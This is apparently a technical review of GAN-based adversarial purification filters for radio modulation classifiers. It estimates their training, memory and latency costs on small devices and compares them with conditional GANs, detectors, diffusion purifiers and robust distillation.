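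The table also shows that analysis by synthesis gets weaker as the latent vector gets longer. A VAE trained on one digit couldn't reproduce an image of the other well with 8 latent numbers, but it could with 32, so the distances no longer separated the classes. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on unusual latent vectors, but it did not significantly improve robustness. These results are a reason to keep the latent vector short when building per-class generators, and to check how closely each generator can match the other classes. For radio signals, the pairs to check first are those with nested phases, such as QPSK and 8PSK.

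### MGAN is a different design

Shtaiwi and colleagues call their system a mixture GAN and cite *MGAN* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) as its basis, but the two have little in common except that both use several generators. MGAN trains all its generators together, without class labels. The generators share every layer except the first. A single discriminator classifies samples as real or generated, and an additional network, C, predicts which generator produced each sample.

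With K generators, each chosen equally often, the training objective is

min over G₁…G_K and C, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G_k(z)))] − β · E[log C_k(G_k(z))]

C_k is the probability that C assigns to generator k, which produced the sample. The first two terms are the usual GAN objective. The third, weighted by β, rewards generators for producing samples that C can tell apart, which pushes them towards different parts of the data.

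In a test with eight clusters of points and four generators, the samples gathered around one cluster with β = 0, gathered around four with β = 0.25, and covered all eight with β = 0.5. At 0.75 and above, the push was too strong and the samples shrank into four tight clumps. The best value depends on the data, and Hoang and colleagues used 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

If the data consist of well-separated groups and there are as many generators as groups, the ideal solution provably assigns one group to each generator. Ten generators trained on CIFAR-10, a set of real photographs, did not divide the images this neatly. Two produced both birds and aeroplanes, and two others produced both cats and dogs, with one showing them in full view and the other in close-up. Another produced cars and trucks, and one collapsed late in training.

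With such a mixture, the choice of generator would not always determine the filter's answer. If the closest match came from the generator that makes cats and dogs, the classifier would still have to decide between the two. The filter might then retain more of the classifier's ability, but the generator could still produce images in between cats and dogs. Shtaiwi and colleagues did not test this design, although it would have addressed their original problem of missing modulation types without needing labels.

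### The results and the missing comparisons

Without an attack or a filter, the radio classifier labelled about 99% of frames correctly, and its few errors were mostly between QPSK and 8PSK. The attacker used black-box FGSM with a substitute classifier that was about 92.5% accurate, and aimed for any wrong label rather than a particular one. The attack worked best on 8PSK, where accuracy fell to 9%.

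With the filter, accuracy on attacked 8PSK frames rose to about 70%, and the average over all four types was about 81%. If the test had equal numbers of each type, the other three averaged about 85%. The published results include both the filter's errors and the classifier's. If the classifier is as accurate on generated frames as on real ones, the filter must have picked the right generator about 82% of the time.

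The 81% is a large improvement over 9%, but the attack was weak, and Shtaiwi and colleagues tested neither PGD nor the Carlini-Wagner attack. They don't give the size of the perturbation, so nobody can compare their result with those of other radio defences. The attacker also didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could copy Schott and colleagues' attack by moving the signal towards the closest output of a generator for the wrong class.

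The accuracy on clean signals with the filter on is also missing, and it matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose accuracy on clean 8PSK frames is 85% with the filter and 99% without it. The filter would then lower accuracy by 14 percentage points on clean frames and raise it by 61 on attacked ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 19% of 8PSK frames.

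Shtaiwi and colleagues didn't test a filter with a single GAN, even one from the training runs that covered all four types. They also didn't try a conditional generator, or a Wasserstein GAN, which might have avoided the collapse. Their results therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from having four generators. Without any further training, they could also have tested skipping the classifier and using the nearest generator's type as the answer. If that also scored about 81%, the classifier would be redundant.

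All the tests used an SNR of 30 dB, which is nearly noise-free. Noise makes the choice between generators less reliable because it randomly moves the signal closer to some outputs and further from others. For a given pair of outputs, noise typically shifts the difference between their squared distances from the signal about 32 times as much at 0 dB as at 30 dB. A filter that picks the right generator 82% of the time at 30 dB could do much worse on a typical radio link.

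### Which data did the tests use?

Shtaiwi and colleagues write that they trained the classifier on RML2016.10a, but their other details don't fit that dataset. Their frames contain 1,024 time samples rather than the dataset's 128, and their noise is about 16 times weaker relative to the signal than in the dataset's cleanest frames. They also describe generating data themselves by simulating a channel with several signal paths and errors in carrier frequency and phase, and they list a carrier frequency of 915 MHz.

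They most likely simulated the frames for the reported tests and used the public dataset only for some earlier training, if at all. A classifier trained on one frame length is very unlikely to reach 99% on another without a conversion step, and they don't mention one. Their 81% should therefore not be compared with figures for RML2016.10a. Longer and cleaner frames contain more evidence of the modulation type, which makes the task easier for the classifier and probably for the filter.

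## What per-class generators cost in training, memory and time

Shtaiwi and colleagues argue that using four generators "does not add any complexity to the system", because training happens offline, before the receiver goes into use. This is nearly true of training, but the receiver also has to store every generator and search all of them for each signal it filters. The memory and computation this takes grow in proportion to the number of classes, C, even when training is offline.

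### Training

Suppose the training set has N samples and training lasts E epochs. A single GAN processes E · N samples. If all classes are equally common, each per-class GAN trains on N/C samples, so together the C GANs process

C · E · (N / C) = E · N

samples. With networks of the same size, the total computation is about the same. The GANs also train independently, so several machines can share the work.

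The equality breaks down when each class has little data. A GAN needs some minimum number of updates, U, before its samples are usable, however small its training set is. With batches of b samples, the total number of updates is

C · max( E·N / (C·b), U )

Shtaiwi and colleagues train for 100 epochs with batches of 12. At these settings, a single GAN trained on 40,000 frames would make about 333,000 updates. Four per-class GANs sharing those frames equally would make about 83,000 each, for the same total. With 24 modulation types, each GAN would make only about 13,900. If each GAN needed 20,000 updates (an invented figure) to produce usable samples, training all 24 would take 480,000 updates, 44% more than the single GAN.

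Extra updates can't replace missing data, though. RML2016.10a covers 11 modulation types at 20 noise levels, with 1,000 samples for each combination. Using only the five cleanest levels would leave 5,000 samples per type. A discriminator may memorise a set that small and then give the generator poor guidance. A single GAN trained on all the types would have 55,000 samples at the same levels, and it could learn their shared features, such as channel effects, once instead of 11 times.

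Training C GANs also takes more monitoring, because the builder has to keep C pairs of networks in balance. Saxena and Cao (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of training problems and proposed solutions, name mode collapse, instability and failure to converge as the major difficulties. A common cause is a mismatch between the generator and the discriminator. If the discriminator can easily tell real samples from generated ones, the gradient it passes to the generator vanishes and the generator stops improving.

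If 90% of training runs succeed, the chance that every GAN succeeds at the first attempt is 66% with four classes, 31% with eleven and 8% with 24. Repeating the failed runs adds only about 11% more runs on average, but noticing the failures is harder. Shtaiwi and colleagues judge their training by scores, which settled at 0.5 for the discriminators after 1,000 iterations and at 0.4 for the generators. In theory, a perfect generator leads to a discriminator score of 0.5, but a discriminator that only guesses would get the same score. The builder also can't tell from the score whether the QPSK generator produces the full variety of QPSK frames.

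A more direct check is to run clean frames through the search and compare the distances. The builder has to test every generator on every type of signal, so C types require C² combinations, which is 16 for four types, 121 for 11 and 576 for 24.

### Memory

If each generator has P parameters and each parameter takes up s bytes, the filter's generators need

C · P · s

bytes. It doesn't need the discriminators, which the builder can leave behind after training.

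Shtaiwi and colleagues don't give the widths of their generator's layers, so its size is unknown. Defense-GAN's generator can serve as a substitute, because Samangouei and colleagues list its layers. They don't state the length of the latent vector, which is assumed here to be 128. A convolutional layer with 5 × 5 filters has 25 weights for each pair of input and output channels, plus one bias for each output channel.

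| Layer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 128 numbers to 4,096 | 528,384 |
| Convolutional, 256 channels to 256 | 1,638,656 |
| Convolutional, 256 channels to 128 | 819,328 |
| Convolutional, 128 channels to 1 | 3,201 |
| Total | 2,989,569 |

At the usual four bytes per parameter, one generator takes up 12 MB, four take up 48 MB and eleven take up 132 MB. A radio classifier built for low-power devices has 230,699 parameters, which take up a little under 1 MB. One generator is 13 times as large as that classifier, and eleven are 143 times as large.

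A real radio generator could be larger or smaller than this. The mixture-GAN work uses frames of 2,048 numbers, compared with 784 in an MNIST image, and its generator has eight convolutional layers instead of three. But a one-dimensional signal filter needs only 5 weights, compared with 25 for an image filter. The single-pass radio cleaner of Zhang, Ma and colleagues has about 38,000 weights, so eleven generators of that size would fit in 1.7 MB.

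Each per-class generator also has less to learn, so the builder may be able to shrink it, as Luzi and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The filter needs C times the memory only if each one is as large as the single generator they replace.

A device that can't hold all the generators in working memory can keep them in slower storage and load one at a time, though loading adds delay. The search also needs working memory, because the gradient computation uses the intermediate results of every layer. Defense-GAN's generator produces about 42,500 such numbers for each start, which take up 170 kB. Ten starts in parallel need 1.7 MB, and ten on each of four generators at once need 6.8 MB.

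### Time per input

One gradient evaluation is a forward and a backward pass through a generator. If it takes time t, and the hardware can run p searches at once without slowing down, filtering one input takes about

C · R · L · t / p

The time cannot fall below L · t, no matter how much hardware is available, because each step of a search starts from the result of the previous one.

Samangouei and colleagues timed their search on an NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X, a high-end graphics card of the mid-2010s. With L = 200, an image took 0.543 seconds with one start, 0.675 seconds with ten and 0.825 seconds with twenty. Running twenty searches took only 52% longer than running one, so a single search must have left most of the card idle.

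Restarts therefore add little time on a graphics card. With L = 100, going from one start to twenty raised the time from 0.27 to 0.41 seconds and nearly doubled accuracy on attacked MNIST images. A processor that can run only one search at a time would take twenty times as long as it does for a single start to get the same improvement.

Samangouei and colleagues consider these times acceptable for most applications, but their filter has one generator. If a per-class filter searches its generators one after another, the time grows in proportion to C, and searching them all together should be faster. The table below shows what a filter would need if it used Defense-GAN's generator, with L = 200 and R = 10 for each class. At L = 200, each start after the tenth added about 0.015 seconds, and the last row is based on the assumption that this rate holds as generators are added. All the multi-generator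 figures are illustrations, not measurements.

| | 1 generator | 4 generators | 11 generators | 24 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.0 million | 12.0 million | 32.9 million | 71.7 million |
| Memory | 12 MB | 48 MB | 132 MB | 287 MB |
| Gradient evaluations per input | 2,000 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 48,000 |
| Time, one after another | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 7.4 s | 16.2 s |
| Time, all together | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 2.2 s | 4.1 s |

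Newer cards are faster, and better software would also help. A single start took 0.543 seconds but each additional one only 0.015, which suggests that about 97% of the time for a single start was fixed overhead, such as launching each operation on the card. Without any of this overhead, four generators with ten starts each would take about 0.6 seconds on the same card.

Search time also slows down building the filter. At 0.675 seconds per search, testing 100 clean frames of each type on every generator would take 18 minutes with four types, 2.3 hours with eleven and almost 11 hours with 24. Reconstructing 50,000 training samples for the classifier would take more than nine hours. A per-class filter needn't take longer than that, because the builder knows each sample's label and can search only the matching generator. But the classifier would then never train on the kind of frames it receives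 when the filter picks the wrong generator.

### How long a radio signal lasts

Shtaiwi and colleagues don't report a sampling rate. At the 16.667 million samples per second of the *CorteXforge* recordings, one of their 1,024-sample frames would last 61 microseconds. About 44,000 more frames would arrive during the 2.7 seconds a filter takes to search four generators in turn, and about 121,000 would arrive during a search of eleven. At 1 million samples per second, a frame lasts about a millisecond, and the filter with four generators would still miss about 2,600 frames for each one it cleaned. It could keep up only if the receiver took fewer than 380 samples per second.

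More hardware can't bring the time below L · t. Finishing 200 steps within 61 microseconds would leave about 0.3 microseconds for each step, which has to include a forward and a backward pass through all eight layers of the radio generator.

Whether the delay matters depends on how the receiver uses the answer. Someone analysing recordings of the radio spectrum can wait several seconds per frame and can choose which frames to check. A listener who wants to decode a transmission can also wait if the sender keeps the same modulation for minutes. But in a mobile network, a user's modulation can change within about a millisecond, so an answer that takes 2.7 seconds is out of date by the time it arrives.

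Radio research is moving towards faster classifiers. In *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, An, Argyriou and colleagues (2025) expect sixth-generation networks to require classifiers that are accurate and fast and use little computation. If a filter takes seconds, a faster classifier behind it makes no noticeable difference to the total time.

### What a small device could manage

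The number of multiplications gives a rough idea of the work on other hardware. A forward pass through Defense-GAN's generator takes about 67 million multiplications, assuming its layers enlarge the image from 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 pixels in the usual way. The backward pass takes about as many. With 2,000 gradient evaluations per generator, one frame takes about 270 billion multiplications for one generator and 1.1 trillion for four.

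A microcontroller, a small processor found in sensors and household appliances, usually has from tens of kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory. One that performs 500 million multiplications per second would need 36 minutes to filter a single frame with four generators. Even one generator might not fit in its memory, since it takes 3 MB when compressed to one byte per parameter.

An accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks, does much better. Suppose one performs a trillion multiplications per second and uses one joule for them. Filtering a frame with four generators would then take about 1.1 seconds and 1.1 joules. A 15-watt-hour (54,000-joule) phone battery would run out after about 50,000 frames, the number in three seconds of continuous signal at the *CorteXforge* rate. Filtering only one frame every ten seconds would use about 0.1 watts, which is manageable for a phone but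 a lot for a sensor that has to run for years on one battery.

These estimates are optimistic, because neural networks rarely use a chip's full speed. The software for many small accelerators also supports only forward passes, but the search needs gradients. *Generative AI for Secure Physical Layer Communications* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) surveys security uses of generative models in radio and describes a spoofing attack in which a GAN imitates another transmitter's signals. The attack's inventors ran it on an embedded graphics processor and on a reprogrammable chip, so GAN generators can run on compact hardware. But the filter needs thousands of forward and backward passes, while producing an imitation takes one forward pass.

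Some builders can't retrain the classifier, so they have to accept part of this cost. *LightPure* (Park, Payani and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a purification method fast enough for mobile devices, points out that classifiers are typically proprietary.

### Does offline training answer the objection?

Radio researchers often object that generative models require too many resources for small devices. Van Huynh, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for Physical Layer Communications*, argue that the computation, storage and communication needed to train and run these models burden internet-connected sensors, phones and drones. Zhao and colleagues, discussing methods for verifying a transmitter's identity, also criticize long training and inference times and call for smaller models.

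When Van Huynh and colleagues describe the radio mixture GAN, they report its accuracy but not the cost of having four generators. The closest criticism of a per-class design is in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, and it concerns a different system, an early detector of unusual radio activity that needed a separately trained copy for each frequency band. They treat this as a limitation and welcome a later detector that covers all the bands with one model.

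Offline training is a good answer to the training part of the objection. Shtaiwi and colleagues trained their GANs on a workstation with an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card, two server processors and 768 GB of memory, and the receiver needs none of that equipment. But training offline doesn't reduce the resources needed to run the filter, which soon exceed those used to train it.

If each of the four GANs trained on 10,000 frames for 100 epochs, together they processed 4 million frames. Processing a frame in training takes more computation than one search step because it updates both networks. If it takes four times as much, which is roughly right for networks of Defense-GAN's size, training took as much computation as 16 million search steps. With L = 200 and R = 10, the filter uses 8,000 search steps per frame, so it would match that total after 2,000 frames, which arrive in about an eighth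 of a second at the *CorteXforge* rate.

Training a model off the device works well when the part that stays on the device is small. Zhao and colleagues describe a sensor network in which each sensor checks its own readings for anomalies with a copy of a three-layer neural network. The sensors run this check without communicating, and they send data to a central server for training far less often than they take readings. A filter with one generator per class could also be trained on a server, but the device would still have to run the search, which is the computationally heavy part.

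### When training does reach the device

The offline argument also depends on training only once. The builder may have to retrain when a new type of signal appears or the radio environment changes.

Per-class generators make it easier to add new modulation types. To add a twelfth type to a filter that has eleven, the builder trains one new GAN on frames of that type and leaves the other generators unchanged. With a single GAN for all types, the builder would have to retrain it on data from all twelve, which takes about twelve times as much computation. Training it on the new type alone would be quicker, but it might then lose the ability to generate the old ones.

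Adding a twelfth generator for a new type, rather than retraining a single generator that covers every type, mainly reduces the training needed. A receiver has to download 12 MB either way. The builder also has to retrain the classifier behind the filter, because it has one output for each type. If the filter searches its generators in turn, the twelfth adds 0.675 seconds to every search. The new generator may also match some of the older types more closely than their own generators do, so the builder needs to test it on the eleven older types and test the eleven older generators on the new type.

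A change in the channel removes the advantage. The generators learn to produce signals as they arrive at the receiver, including distortion from reflections and from small errors in frequency and phase. If the receiver moves from an open field to a factory, all the generators may become inaccurate at once, and the builder has to collect new data for every type. Van Huynh and colleagues warn that generative models still need a lot of data and long training to adapt, so they may not keep up with changes caused by movement, obstacles or interference.

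It is uncertain how often this would happen. Van Huynh and colleagues also describe a GAN that estimates the properties of a radio channel. As with the filter, the GAN is trained offline, and the receiver then searches for the latent vector that best fits the incoming signal. It kept working without retraining when the number of signal paths changed. However, estimating a channel is a different task from telling modulation types apart, and Shtaiwi and colleagues tested their filter on only one kind of simulated channel.

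Offline training can shorten adaptation without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues report on an anti-jamming system that first trained in a radio environment simulated by a GAN. It then took about 90 seconds to settle on its best strategy, compared with 160 seconds for a system that learned from scratch in the real environment. For a receiver in a moving car, the channel could change many times in 90 seconds.

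If new data are available only at the receiver, the device has to either train the GANs itself or send its recordings elsewhere. Training needs much more memory than filtering. With Adam, the optimiser Shtaiwi and colleagues use, each parameter takes up 16 bytes instead of four, because its gradient and two running averages are stored as well. Defense-GAN's discriminator has about 1 million parameters, and training it together with the generator would need about 64 MB, plus memory for each batch's intermediate results. The device can train the GANs one at a time, so the memory needed doesn't grow with C, but the training time does if every type has the same amount of new data.

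Several devices could also share the training. *A Lightweight Decentralized-Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Method for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes decentralised training for the classifier. For generative models, Van Huynh and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends a server only the changes to its model. They expect this to reduce network traffic because the raw data stay on the device.

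Federated training with one GAN per class could easily increase traffic rather than reduce it. An update for one generator and its discriminator takes up about 16 MB at four bytes per parameter, so updates for four pairs take up 64 MB. A frame of 2,048 numbers takes up 8 kB, and 10,000 frames of each of the four types come to 328 MB. After about five rounds of updates, a device would have uploaded as much data as if it had sent the recordings. With a single GAN for all four types, this would take about twenty rounds. Federated training often takes hundreds of rounds, so a device would usually upload less data by sending the recordings, if its owner is willing to share them.

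## Cheaper designs for small devices

Some designs for small devices share one generator between the classes, run fewer searches, or move the work to a server. Others replace the GAN with a fast diffusion model, or drop the filter and make the classifier more robust.

### One generator for all classes

A conditional generator is one network that produces BPSK or 16QAM depending on the class label it receives. The first layer of Defense-GAN's generator has 4,096 outputs, so each class label would add 4,096 weights. With eleven classes, the generator would grow from 2.99 million to 3.03 million parameters, or about 12 MB, compared with 132 MB for eleven separate generators. A compromise is to use separate generators that share every layer except the first, as MGAN does. Eleven Defense-GAN generators built this way would take up 33 MB.

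Neither design makes the search faster. The true class of the input is unknown, so the filter has to run the search for each label, as Alirezaei and Tasdizen did. With 200 steps and ten starts per label, eleven classes still require 22,000 gradient evaluations.

A conditional generator keeps the main theoretical advantage of separate generators. Because labels are discrete, its range can consist of a separate piece for each class, with no blends of classes. It should also be less likely to leave out a whole class, which the single radio GAN did. If the discriminator also receives the label, it can learn to reject a QPSK frame labelled as 16QAM.

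The drawback of a conditional GAN is that all the classes compete for the same parameters. In image tests by Luzi and colleagues, a conditional GAN did no better than an ordinary one, but a set of small separate generators did better. Adding a modulation type also means retraining the whole network.

Radio researchers already use conditional GANs, mostly to produce extra training data for classifiers. Lee and Lee (2022) note in *UniQGAN* that earlier methods trained a separate model for each noise level. Their GAN takes the modulation type and noise level as inputs, so one model covers every combination. In a longer paper with the same name, Lee and Lee (2024) report that the extra data make classifiers more accurate and more robust to attacks.

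Both papers report shorter training times. A rough calculation shows where such a saving could come from. Training a separate GAN for every combination of noise level and modulation type in RML2016.10a would require 220 GANs. One GAN trained on all 220,000 samples for 100 epochs, in batches of 12, makes about 1.8 million updates. Dividing these among 220 GANs would give each about 8,300. If each needed at least 20,000, the invented minimum from the previous section, the total would rise to 4.4 million.

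UniQGAN generates constellation diagrams, which plot I against Q without recording the order of the samples. It is not a filter, and turning it into one would take more than adding a search. A filter built from it could protect only a classifier that takes these diagrams as input.

### Running fewer searches

The system can first run the unprotected classifier on the raw input, then search only the generators for the three highest-scoring classes. With eleven classes, this cuts the number of gradient evaluations from 22,000 to 6,000. It saves no memory, because any of the generators may be needed.

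A detector can reduce computation further by sending only suspicious inputs to the filter. The 2025 radio defence by Dong and colleagues works this way, although it doesn't use a GAN. Their detector sends about 97% of unattacked signals straight to the classifier. It flags nearly all PGD attacks of medium or high strength, but fewer Carlini-Wagner attacks. Judging by its layer sizes, it has about 170,000 parameters and needs roughly 20 million multiplications per signal, compared with about 270 billion for searching a single generator.

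The table combines the two shortcuts for a filter with eleven generators. It assumes that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and that the detector flags 90% of attacks and 3% of clean inputs, which together make up 3.1% of all inputs. The times assume that the filter searches its generators one at a time on the graphics card from the Defense-GAN tests, and they exclude the time the detector and classifier take.

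| Generators searched | Average gradient evaluations per input | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven, for every input | 22,000 | 7.4 s |
| Top three, for every input | 6,000 | 2.0 s |
| All eleven, for flagged inputs | 679 | 0.23 s |
| Top three, for flagged inputs | 185 | 0.06 s |

Together, the shortcuts reduce the average work by a factor of almost 120. The filter is still too slow for a continuous signal, since about 1,000 frames would arrive in 0.06 seconds at the *CorteXforge* rate. A flagged frame is also delayed by the full two seconds.

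The detector also improves clean accuracy, because the filter can't damage inputs it never processes. Suppose the classifier gets 99% of clean frames right without the filter and 85% with it. If only 3% of clean frames go through the filter, overall clean accuracy is 98.6%.

An attacker can exploit both shortcuts. An ordinary attack has to raise one wrong class above the right one. If it raises three wrong classes, the filter never searches the right class's generator and can't recover the signal. This probably takes a larger perturbation, but the attacker needs gradients only from the classifier, not the generators. An attack that gets past the detector avoids the filter. An attacker can also send frames designed to be flagged, which would increase the filter's work up to 32 times, drain the battery and delay other inputs.

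Dong and colleagues also need examples of the attack to treat flagged signals. They use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs, to find the points in the signal that mislead the classifier most. They remove those points and retrain the classifier on attacked signals shortened in the same way. At the highest perturbation strength, this raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points under FGSM and 34 under PGD. But they use 330 signals whose modulation the receiver already knows, and they assume these have undergone the same attack as the unknown ones.

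### Replacing the search with an encoder

An encoder's estimate of the latent vector can replace the search or shorten it by providing a better starting point. With one start and 50 steps, each generator would need 50 gradient evaluations instead of 2,000, and eleven generators would need 550. Running the eleven searches one after another on the same graphics card would take about 1.5 seconds. An encoder about the size of Defense-GAN's discriminator would add 4 MB, while a separate one for each class would add 44 MB in total.

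If the filter uses the estimate without any search, the encoder and generator act as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. MagNet, an early image filter, works this way. Khalili and colleagues, who developed the mobile filter LightPure, describe MagNet as a collection of autoencoders, one of which is picked at random for each input. The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to know which one to target.

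Encoders are fast, but they also make it easy for an attacker to compute gradients through the filter. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an earlier radio defence, which combined an adversarially trained classifier with an autoencoder and rejected any signal that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild closely. The original tests used an attack that ignored the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues changed the attack to fool the classifier first and then reduce the reconstruction error until the signal passed. Accuracy fell to 10%, even though they counted a rejected attack as a correct answer.

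That autoencoder detected attacks rather than cleaning signals, but an attacker could similarly use gradients against an encoder that supplies latent vectors. A short search starting from the encoder's guess may correct some errors, but not if the guess leads the search to a poor local minimum.

### Moving the filter to a nearby server

A device with too little memory can send its inputs to an edge server, a computer close enough to answer quickly. Li, Ota and colleagues (2020), in *DeSVig*, designed such a system for factories, where classifiers might identify the components on a circuit board. It rejects inputs and doesn't clean them:

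1. The device classifies an image and sends the label to a controller, along with a copy of the image that has noise added for privacy.
2. A conditional GAN on the controller generates an image with that label.
3. The controller shrinks both images to 8 × 8 pixels and marks each pixel as brighter or darker than the image's average. This gives two 64-bit codes.
4. If the codes differ too much, the controller reports an attack.

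The check is fast because it generates one image instead of searching for the best match. On handwritten digits, the total delay was 0.062 seconds with DeSVig and 0.060 without it, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 seconds for four other defences. The networks ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer.

The comparison is fast but crude. If the label is "3", the GAN produces a 3, but not necessarily in the same handwriting. Reducing the images to 64 bits hides some of that variation, but also hides details that might distinguish a 3 from an 8. Li and colleagues report 96% to 98% accuracy under three attacks, but they tested only 100 clean and 100 adversarial digits. One of the attacks was so weak that the undefended classifier still scored 90%. The attacks were also not designed to evade the check. An attacker who knew about it could choose a wrong label whose typical image has a similar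 code.

This method would not work on raw radio frames. Two QPSK frames with different messages can differ at most of their time steps, so a randomly generated QPSK frame can't be used to check a real one. The server would have to search for a frame that matches the message, which would bring back most of the computation that the method avoids.

Attackers could also exploit the timing in Li and colleagues' design. The controller has 0.35 milliseconds to decide, after which the system uses the classifier's answer anyway. The measured extra delay was about 2 milliseconds, so the decision would arrive too late. Controllers can pass excess work to their neighbours, but an attacker who overloads enough of them could get inputs through unchecked.

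A server could also run the full per-class search. The device would then need neither the 132 MB of memory nor the energy for the search, although the total computation would stay the same. The main limit is the network. A continuous recording at the *CorteXforge* rate, with four bytes for each I or Q value, produces 133 MB per second, which is more than a gigabit connection can carry, but sending one 8 kB frame every ten seconds is easy. A radio receiver under attack may lose its connection to the server, because a jammer can block that link too.

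### Cleaning with diffusion models

Most recent research on cleaning images uses diffusion models. The best-known method, DiffPure, comes from the 2022 paper *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first adds random noise n to the input x:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

Here ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the input remains. A network trained to remove noise then works back to a clean image in many small steps.

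The added noise masks the perturbation. If ᾱ = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the typical size of the noise is 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale becomes at most 0.06 on this one, about a fifth the size of the noise. When the network removes the noise, it fills in typical image detail and should remove much of the perturbation too. Too much noise would also erase the content that the classifier needs. According to Khalili and colleagues, running 7.5% to 15% of the full diffusion process is enough, or 75 to 150 steps out of 1,000.

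Diffusion models replaced GANs in this research for several reasons. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) cites the more stable training of diffusion models. *MSID* (Popovici, 2025) adds that they often generate better images, and that the randomness in each run may make attacks harder. Khalili and colleagues link the weaker results of GAN filters to mode collapse and a lack of randomness. DiffPure also keeps Defense-GAN's advantages of needing no attack examples and leaving the classifier unchanged.

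Popovici notes that existing diffusion cleaners are vulnerable to attacks that change an image's colours. MSID covers parts of the image to find the regions that most affect the classifier's output, then repaints only those regions. It reached 75% accuracy under a colour attack on CIFAR-10, but finding the regions takes many extra classifier runs.

Diffusion is slow because each step needs the result of the one before and takes a full pass through a large network. Khalili and colleagues found that diffusion cleaning takes hundreds of milliseconds per image on a typical mobile device. Taking bigger steps doesn't work, because each step approximates the possible results with a bell-shaped distribution, which is accurate only when the step is small. In the earlier example, where the data take only the values −2 and 2, a noisy value of 0 could have come from either. A single large step would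 most likely give a value in between, which is never correct.

Their own method, LightPure, uses a GAN again to solve this problem. It adds the noise in one step, and the generator removes it in a single pass. The generator isn't limited to bell-shaped distributions, so it can produce one plausible image instead of averaging several. During training, a discriminator checks whether the result is realistic, and a second loss term keeps it similar to the original.

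Khalili and colleagues ran LightPure on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor for devices such as robots and drones. It was up to ten times as fast as diffusion cleaners and twice as fast as GAN-based ones, which suggests that it takes tens of milliseconds per image. They report slightly better accuracy and robustness than either. Their tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs included white-box attacks, in which the attacker had access to the cleaner's gradients.

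Lei and colleagues also reduced the cleaning to one step, but they kept the diffusion model. Their method uses a consistency model, which learns to jump directly from a noisy image to the result that the slow process would reach. It works on a compressed version of the image, z, and adds an adversarial perturbation δ to the random noise in training:

z_t = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · (n + δ)

The network therefore learns to remove both together, but training it requires attack examples and a classifier to create them. An outline of the objects in the input image guides the cleaning, so the result keeps the image's original content. On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues report 74.2% accuracy under attack and a cleaning time of 0.1 seconds, about a hundred times as fast as conventional diffusion methods. On a small device, memory may be a bigger obstacle than time, because image diffusion models of this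 type usually have hundreds of millions of parameters, which would take up more than 1 GB.

A fast first step can also reduce the computation needed. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* first smooths the image with an anti-aliasing filter, then restores the detail with a diffusion model designed to sharpen images. The paper reports that the smoothing step neutralises many attacks in less than a second and calls this practical for real-time use.

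That may be true for a photograph, but about 16,000 radio frames would arrive each second at the *CorteXforge* rate, and 1,600 in the 0.1 seconds that Lei and colleagues need. These cleaners are also all designed for images, so a radio version would need a diffusion model trained on signals, and its speed would depend on how small that model could be.

### Making a small classifier robust

If the builder can retrain the classifier, adversarial training may make a filter unnecessary, but small networks benefit less from it than large ones. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference under white-box PGD on two transformers, a large one with 801,675 parameters (about 3.2 MB) and a compact one with 230,699 (about 0.9 MB).

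| Perturbation power relative to noise | Large, adversarially trained | Compact, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 1/100 | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| 1/10 | 63.1% | 50.8% |

They closed much of this gap with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". A transformer divides the signal into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on every other patch. These weights form an attention map. The student learns to label attacked signals correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps on those signals, by minimising

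loss(S(x′), y) + Σ ||A_T − A_S||

S(x′) is the student's output for an attacked signal x′, y is the correct label, and A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's attention maps. The teacher has four layers and the student has two, so the sum compares each student layer with three teacher layers.

At the highest perturbation level in the table, the distilled student scored about 63% under PGD, roughly the same as the large network. A compact transformer with ordinary training scored about 37%. On a second dataset with more realistic noise and fading, distillation beat adversarial training by 10 to 19 percentage points when the perturbation had 1/100 the power of one of the two noise sources.

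These tests are more demanding than the radio mixture GAN's, because the attacker had full access to the only network in the system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a smoother loss, whose average gradient was 0.015, compared with 0.039 after adversarial training and 0.066 after ordinary training. Small gradients can also make PGD fail against a classifier that isn't robust, but the other results don't suggest that this happened. Attacks transferred from a different transformer were weaker than the white-box attack, leaving accuracy at 80%. Zhang and colleagues report parameter counts but not running times, so the speed on a real low-power device is unknown.

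Pruning can shrink a network further by setting unimportant weights to zero. Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, used a radio classifier with 2.83 million parameters, 2.7 million of them in one layer. They distilled a teacher with 10 million parameters into it, then set 96.5% of the large layer's weights to zero, leaving about 94,000 in that layer. If every remaining weight in the network takes four bytes, and those in the pruned layer take another four to record their positions, the network shrinks from 11.3 MB to about 1.3 MB. It runs faster only if the device's software can skip the zeros.

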